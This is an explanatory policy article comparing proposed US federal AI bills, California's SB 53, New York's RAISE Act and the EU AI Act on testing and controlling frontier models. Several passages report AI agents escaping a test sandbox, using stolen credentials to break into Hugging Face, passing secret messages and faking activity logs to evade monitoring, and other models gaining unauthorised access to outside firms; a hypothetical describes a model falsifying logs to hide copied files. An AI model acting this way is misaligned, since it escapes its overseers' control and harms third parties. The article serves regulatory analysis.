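On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

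These numbers are nearly the same as those in the June draft, but that draft used them to determine which risks a company had to plan for, so a low figure made the law stricter. Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could act. Under it, the government could not block a model likely to cause $900 million of damage, or one whose danger was grave but not imminent. Imminence is especially hard to show before release, when nobody outside the company has used the model.

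Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would do the testing. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The draft would also preempt some state laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. That could happen if courts read the bill's new threshold as a limit on officials' existing powers. Anthropic's spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

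### Three stronger bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the proposals that followed were tougher. On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which was followed by a discussion draft. On 3 December Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan had meanwhile revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

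Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. They differ on most of the questions that determine how such a system would work.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, from both parties | Schiff, a Democrat | Trahan, a Democrat |
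| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who sets safety standards | The government | The new Commerce regulator | No binding federal standards |
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary | The government, by refusing approval | The government |
| Is a licence needed? | No general licence, but models must meet the standards | Yes, before release | No |
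| Does stronger state law survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows the biggest change since June, when getting a bipartisan draft required a three-year override of state law. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wanted room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Republicans who care about states' rights also dislike preemption, so allowing stricter state laws may help the bill as well as lose it votes.

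Under the MONITOR Act's licence, a developer must get approval before every covered release, so the model stays unreleased if officials do nothing. Under the other two bills, a developer can generally release a model unless officials step in. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they often are at present, because a licence then makes the company wait, while a power to block releases leaves the public exposed to a possibly unsafe model unless officials use it. Hashim and colleagues thought Schiff's bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does by informal pressure.

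The SAFE AI Act would change the testing centre most. The centre's evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, as well as before release. The centre could also require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that these powers would let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models did unintended things that harmed third parties.

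That would make the centre a regulator, and companies might then be less candid with it, which is also a worry about giving AISI such powers. The risk may be smaller when testers work inside the company, because they rely less on what it tells them. But testers who spend every day with a company's staff can come to see things the staff's way. Bank supervisors who work inside large banks face the same risk, and one common remedy is to rotate them between banks.

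Staffing would be difficult. Five evaluators at each of the six companies in the White House accord would take up all 30 appointments in the 2024 Senate bill, leaving nobody to design tests or study the results. The centre couldn't do this work on a budget of $10 million, so the SAFE AI Act depends on a large appropriation as much as on its legal powers.

Its timetable is also slow for a bill about the pace of AI development. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most duties would begin only after 18 months. Even if the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, companies would not have to meet most of those duties until September 2028. Some delay is unavoidable, because officials need to hire people and write standards before anyone can comply.

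### The sponsors and their opponents

The sponsors argue that companies shouldn't set their own safety rules. Jacobs pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Maloy said, more mildly, that developers should show they have "done their homework" and let an outsider check it. Schiff argued in September that Congress had failed to regulate social media and shouldn't repeat the mistake with AI. He also praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

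Republican leaders mostly prefer to leave the companies alone. House Speaker Mike Johnson said they "can self-regulate" and could slow down if they wanted, but that America would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Johnson's point about China is a serious objection to a moratorium, but none of the three bills in the table proposes one. An 18-month lead time and a power to stop individual models would set American developers back far less than a moratorium would.

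Other Republicans fall in between. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring from the Senate, rejected the word "hoax" and wanted the industry to write rules that Congress could then partly turn into law. Cruz has said he wants "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, but also that any federal standard must deal with the patchwork of state laws. That requirement puts him at odds with all three December bills. A compromise would probably have to bring back some preemption, perhaps only of state rules that directly contradict federal ones.

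Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, moved in the other direction after the October leak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. The power to block training goes much further than the October draft, which dealt with a model's release or use.

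David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies ask for rules they can easily afford to follow so that smaller rivals can't compete. It deserves serious consideration, because Anthropic has lawyers and safety researchers that a new company lacks, and a licensing system could let officials keep newcomers waiting for months. Critics also had good reason to look closely at what Anthropic was asking for, because the October draft limited the government's power to intervene and let companies pay their evaluators.

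The charge of favouring incumbents fits the November plan less well. A government that could block Anthropic's training runs, or make it wait three months before using its best model, would burden the leading companies most. Revenue thresholds can also spare small firms. Whether a law favours incumbents depends less on who supports it than on its details, especially how long approval takes, how much it costs, and whether the people who write the tests come from the companies being tested.

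### What changes in January 2027

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, put the Democrats ahead of the Republicans by 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will choose the committee chairs in both houses. Cantwell may take over the Commerce Committee from Cruz, and Johnson will no longer decide which bills reach the House floor.

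Oversight will change first because it doesn't need the president's signature. In January Democrats will be able to subpoena answers from the Commerce Department, which until now they could only request by letter. WilmerHale expects them to ask how the centre's mission has changed since its two renamings, which models it is evaluating, and how turnover among directors and staff has affected its independence. They could also ask for its unpublished test results. Companies will probably face questions too. WilmerHale advised clients to be careful about making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators.

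The centre's budget may be the next easiest thing to change. Congress can put more money for a small office into a spending bill that the president wants for other reasons. Obernolte and Babin have both said that $20 million is too low, so an increase could attract Republican votes.

New powers over companies will be much harder to pass. Under the Senate's usual rules, most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so 55 Democrats would need five Republicans. Trump, who remains president until January 2029, might then veto a bill strong enough to satisfy its present sponsors. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, which on WilmerHale's count means 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate, even if no Democrat defected. However, Trump has sometimes changed his mind about AI, and the summer's incidents have already pushed his administration further than it wanted to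 go.

As of early December 2026, all of these measures are still proposals. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, included only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images shared without consent, including AI fakes. The committee's proposal for a permanent centre and the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts are bills, the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, and the plans from Cantwell and Amodei are outlines. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January, and committees will have to repeat any votes.

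## California and New York: binding rules without a testing institute

While Congress debated its bills, three states passed laws on frontier models. California's has applied since 1 January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's starts during 2027. The think tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. No state had a body like AISI, so legislators required the companies themselves to describe the risks and made it illegal to mislead the public about them.

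### What California dropped

California's legislature had first passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, by San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener. According to the news site Mission Local, it would have required developers to work out whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, get a yearly audit by an outside firm, and have a kill switch. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical", and he vetoed the bill in September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his objection that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security".

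Newsom then convened a group of experts, who proposed that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and that public bodies check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) summarises this approach in its title. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that plan but lost much of the checking on its way through the legislature. One version required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give auditing firms time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law requires neither audits nor a kill switch. Late changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a California Legislature analysis. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

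### What developers must publish

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model must publish basic facts when releasing it and must report serious incidents. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, was above $500 million in the previous year.

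A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it prevents theft of the model, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The company decides how to handle each subject. It must describe how it "approaches" using third parties for testing, but it could presumably comply by writing that it seldom uses them. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them.

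A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, even if no customer was misled, so these promises have firmer legal backing than those in the White House accord. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This matters because companies sometimes retreat from their promises. The Future of Life Institute's latest safety index, cited by KQED, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain red lines.

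California requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The British business committee listed internal use among its ten gaps. The summaries give California officials some information about it, but the officials have no right to see the models.

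After the companies themselves, their employees may be the state's best source of information. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who warn the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed such a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

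### New York's office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also started out stronger. An earlier version, reproduced by Counsel Stack, required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and barred them from releasing some dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a version that took much of its text from California's law but kept several of New York's provisions.

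Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. She had complained in a memorandum that the original imposed broad obligations without being specific enough (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The thresholds now match California's (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

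| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone may die or be seriously hurt imminently | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services |
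| Who sues | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (Public.Law, 2026) sets the New York penalties. In both states, the penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller laboratory with a frontier model must report an incident but can't be fined under these provisions for failing to do so. The fines are modest for large developers, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day. Its executives would probably worry more about the lawsuit itself and the documents that might come out in court.

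New York's main addition is a permanent regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid their share of the cost of administering the law. The statement names the company's owners and contacts, and DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The scheme is closer to a paid register than to a licence. Hadfield and her co-authors wanted a register to include the power to halt a model, but the section doesn't include it.

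*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets New York's DIGIT write rules, including new reporting duties. California gives its officials much less authority. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. If developers start building dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, California will need a new statute to cover them.

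Registration opened on 10 November 2026. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). DIGIT was still very small. Its first full-time employee was its deputy director, Marc Gilman, previously the top lawyer at the compliance company Theta Lake (張, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, 2026, a Chinese-language news report).

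On the day registration opened, Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University that may in time give New York some testers. 張 reports that it will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks, with more than 80 researchers from around the state. The centre has $55 million in funding, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). That is more than five times what Congress gave the federal centre for fiscal 2026. But the RAISE Act's reporting duties cover documents, so the Binghamton researchers will probably need a developer's consent to test a model before release, as AISI does. Companies may also give the results little weight. At a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to automatically hold back a model that had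 not passed an independent safety test.

### A developer finds a serious incident

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that a model they use to write code has been falsifying its activity logs during ordinary work. Nobody has been hurt, but the model did this to keep the company's monitoring from detecting that it had copied files to an outside server.

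Under SB 53, deception of this kind counts as a critical safety incident if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The law defines a catastrophe much as the June draft in Congress does, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The company's lawyers therefore have to decide whether the falsified logs show a materially higher risk of harm on that scale. If they conclude that the logs do, the following deadlines apply.

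1. If someone might die or be seriously injured imminently, perhaps because the model had got into a hospital's systems, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.
2. The company must report to DIGIT by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the company determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has, so its lawyers can't postpone the deadline by debating the matter for a month.
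3. The company must report to California's Office of Emergency Services by 16 March, through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal.

Incident reports in both states include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Officials must review each report and may pass it to other parts of government. In New York, DIGIT must consider sending it to the Attorney General. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests, so the public may not learn of an incident until it appears in an annual summary that doesn't name the company.

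The reporting provisions don't allow officials to inspect the model or its logs, or order the company to switch the model off. The Attorney General can sue if the company reported late, made a false statement or broke its own framework. If it reported honestly and on time and followed its framework, it has broken neither law, however alarming the incident. If its lawyers had decided on Monday that the risk of catastrophe was no higher than before, neither office would have received a report. The offices also have no testers who might have found the problem independently.

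### The hack that didn't count

Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026. To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and used stolen credentials to break into its systems. Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents took part.

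Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED explained that the law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

That last point is debatable, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Later in August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, published an investigation which found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That sounds much like deceiving the developer to escape its monitoring. A lawyer for the state could have argued that this part of the definition applied, but would still have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

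Snow had given his answer before those findings came out. OpenAI had let the investigators in voluntarily and set the terms. They could examine only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to study how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A state with its own testers and a right of access could have investigated those questions. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, so some of the answers may still come out.

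Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack, though he has an obvious interest in thinking so. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI also argued that mandatory audits could have helped prevent such incidents. A good auditor might well have asked why the sandbox had a link to the outside. The kill switch would have been less useful, because a developer has to notice an attack before it can shut it down, and OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its own test until days after Hugging Face had detected and stopped it.

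In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Nobody outside the state government can easily tell how the current law is working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The Office of Emergency Services' first annual summary of incidents is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027, and New York's first is due a year later.

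New York's 72-hour deadline alone would not have changed much, because it applies only to incidents that a company has to report. New York took much of its text from California, so the same hack might fall outside New York's law too.

### When a federal report can replace a state one

Both laws let developers meet the state's incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard instead. The state office must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that then declares it will follow the federal requirements, and does so, has complied with the state's. This option doesn't apply to the published framework.

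Once a developer has opted into a designated guidance document, failing to follow it breaks state law, even though such documents are normally not binding. If the federal testing centre published a good enough guideline on reporting incidents, California could make it enforceable against companies that chose it, without action by Congress.

The state doesn't require a developer that takes this route to send it a copy of the federal report. California officials might therefore know less than they do now, especially if the federal agency kept its reports secret. New York's law avoids this problem by requiring the developer to send DIGIT a copy at the same time.

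### A patchwork of state laws

The main objection to these laws, raised by Republicans in Congress but not only by them, is that they create a patchwork of state rules. Two California Democrats, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they didn't regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still thought regulation belonged at the federal level. California's legislators evidently see merit in this objection too, since SB 53 bars cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

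The states reply that they are copying each other on purpose. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, thought matching laws might also be harder for the federal government to override. OpenAI and Anthropic have supported the RAISE Act and welcomed similar rules in two large states, though 張 reports that the industry had lobbied against the act for a year.

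The reply is convincing for now. A company can meet both incident deadlines by reporting to everyone within 72 hours, and can presumably write one framework detailed enough for both states. Registering in New York adds some paperwork and a fee. This gives a business with more than $500 million in revenue little reason to move, and it is also a weak reason to override state law.

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced several much stronger bills. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed two of them. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would build on SB 53, and Mowshowitz expected something like it to pass. SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would limit how much computing power companies could use for AI research, make them wait before using a new model in that research, and possibly cap how fast their models improve. Another bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

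A limit on how fast a company may improve its models would affect every state and most other countries. If New York set a different limit, a developer couldn't comply with both just by filing an extra form. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) noted that the preemption draft in Congress could also conflict with some of the new proposals on testing and controlling AI development.

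Limits on research would also be much harder to enforce without testers. An official can check whether a company has published a framework just by looking at its website, but California would need experts and a legal right of access to the company to measure how quickly its unreleased models were improving.

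## European Union: one office that tests models and enforces the law

The European Union's AI Office tests frontier models and can also enforce the AI Act on the companies that build them. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU has two legislative bodies, the elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states sit. They passed the Act in 2024, and it applies directly in every member state.

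Most of the Act covers AI products, such as software for sorting job applications, and national authorities enforce much of that part. But only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and it must entrust this work to the AI Office, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). A Dutch regulator that thinks a model is dangerous can ask the Commission to act but can't enforce these rules itself.

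### Which models the strictest rules cover

Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses a "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of very large-scale harm), the developer must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control as examples of systemic risk.

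The main test is the amount of computation used in training. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, officials presume that a model belongs in the stricter group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's threshold is ten times higher. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of one) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The EU has no revenue threshold, so a new company with little income still has to comply.

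The Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated rule as the technology develops. Parliament and the Council don't have to vote for the change, but either can block it, normally within three months. California's officials can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the stricter group if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't belong in the stricter group, but the Commission decides, according to the text of Article 52 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

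### What the Commission can demand and order

An investigation will usually start with a request for documents. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can require a developer to hand over its technical documentation and anything else needed to check whether it is following the law. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

If the documents don't settle the question, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and can demand access to the model and its source code.

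*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, from July 2026, sets out what that access could include. Testers can get as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the computers it runs on. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the tests. Otherwise the company could see which questions the testers asked and train the model to do better on them.

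Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine.

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, gave misleading information, refused access or disobeyed an order. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would be more than €9 billion, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

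The AI Office can also get warnings from outside. Companies that build products on a model may complain to the office about the model's developer (Springlex, *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, 2024). In June 2026, the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to two-year terms on a scientific panel that advises the office (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

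Under *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the stricter group. A majority of the members must support an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), and the Commission can decline to act on it. The panel can also ask the Commission to get information from a developer if a third of its members support the request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

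### Following a dangerous model through the law

Suppose an American developer trains a large model in early 2027.

1. On 1 February it realises that training will take more than 10²⁵ calculations. It has two weeks to notify the Commission, so it must do so by 15 February.
2. It assesses the risks, adds filters and releases the model in the EU in May. It doesn't need anyone's permission.
3. In June, members of the scientific panel see evidence that the model could help untrained people make a dangerous pathogen. At least 31 of the 60 members vote to send a qualified alert.
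4. The AI Office tells the Board and asks for the developer's test records. The company tested the model only with its filters on, so the records don't reveal how much it could help someone who got round them.
5. The office consults the Board about an evaluation, and the Commission orders the developer to provide a version without filters by a fixed date. Outside experts run a human uplift test, which shows that the model helps untrained people a great deal.
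6. The office starts a "structured dialogue", an optional negotiation. The developer offers to strengthen its filters and check the identity of users who want help with laboratory work. If the Commission is satisfied, it can make these promises binding and declare the matter closed.
7. If it isn't satisfied, the Commission can demand better safeguards, or order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.
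8. If the developer refuses, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It can then impose a fine of up to €600 million if the developer's turnover is €20 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine, but can also increase it.

Many cases would probably end in binding promises, which Christoph compares to settlements in EU competition law. But the Act sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation, and people could be using the model for months in the meantime.

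In an emergency, the Commission's July regulation allows it to impose interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including an order to keep a model off the market. The Commission would have to show that there is an urgent risk of serious damage and that the developer appears, at first sight, to have broken the Act. This is the closest thing in EU law to a power to block a frontier model before release.

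A court might not accept it, however. Parliament and the Council did not include interim measures in Article 93, and they asked the Commission to write a regulation on procedure. A developer could argue that the Commission had used that regulation to give itself a power the legislature did not grant.

Even a valid order to withdraw the model would have limited effect, because the developer could keep selling it and using it internally in other countries.

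### Which powers the Commission has used

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand documents, test models, issue orders and impose fines began a year later. During that year, the AI Office could ask developers for information but couldn't punish a refusal.

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, shortly before the AI Office's powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. He urged the office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

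On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Dozens of companies received them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

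The Commission's language then got tougher. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping human control.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. The request to OpenAI concerned the Hugging Face hack, and the one to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were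 not enough.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the first formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic might open that month or in January (Faisal, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The Commission had not yet announced a fine, an evaluation under Article 92 or an order to restrict a model.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents broke into a real company. The Commission could also argue that a developer that plans to sell a model has to manage its risks during testing.

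*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that a Google model had also got into the systems of three real companies during a test. If the Act doesn't apply to such tests, the AI Office will have much less power over unreleased models.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives them few instructions for doing so. Parliament and the Council therefore told the AI Office to encourage a code of practice. The office appointed 13 independent experts to write it. More than 1,000 organisations and individuals contributed, including AI companies, academics and campaign groups. The experts revised several drafts and published the final Code in July 2025, more than two months late.

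The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models, who must write a framework for managing risk, give the AI Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, let independent evaluators test the model.

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines. Developers have two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten if someone dies and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day deadline applies if a model copies its own weights to an outside server.

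The Code is much less exact about how much risk is acceptable. Each company defines its own risk levels and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office can challenge the explanation, but it has no common score to compare the model with. Schwab and colleagues found that a pass mark was missing around the world, and it is largely missing in the EU too.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the rules would stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*.

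Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta, which didn't sign, still has to obey the Act and must show in some other way that it does. Christoph notes that the Commission promised signatories more trust and told other developers to expect more requests for information. The Commission also takes a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### Who now writes the rules

Parliament and the Council decided which duties developers have. Other people wrote most of the details an engineer would need to carry them out.

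| What the rule settles | Who writes it | Can Parliament block it? |
|---|---|---|
| That developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | Parliament and the Council, in the Act | Yes, because it must vote for any change |
| The compute threshold | The Commission, by delegated rule, once it changes the figure in the Act | Yes, and so can the Council |
| What access testers get, and interim measures | The Commission, with a committee of member states | No |
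| How to assess risks and how fast to report incidents | Independent experts, in the Code of Practice | No |
| How much risk is acceptable | Each developer, under the Code | No |

Leaving the choice of tests until later was sensible. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators would have chosen poor tests then. The legislature also keeps some control, because the Code can't remove a duty that Parliament and the Council created in the Act.

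But Parliament had little influence over the Code itself. In March 2025, several members who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen that a draft made assessing some risks voluntary, though they had meant it to be compulsory. They could complain to the Commission but had no vote on the text. Members of the public who want a stricter deadline for reporting incidents therefore have no obvious politician to hold responsible for the current one.

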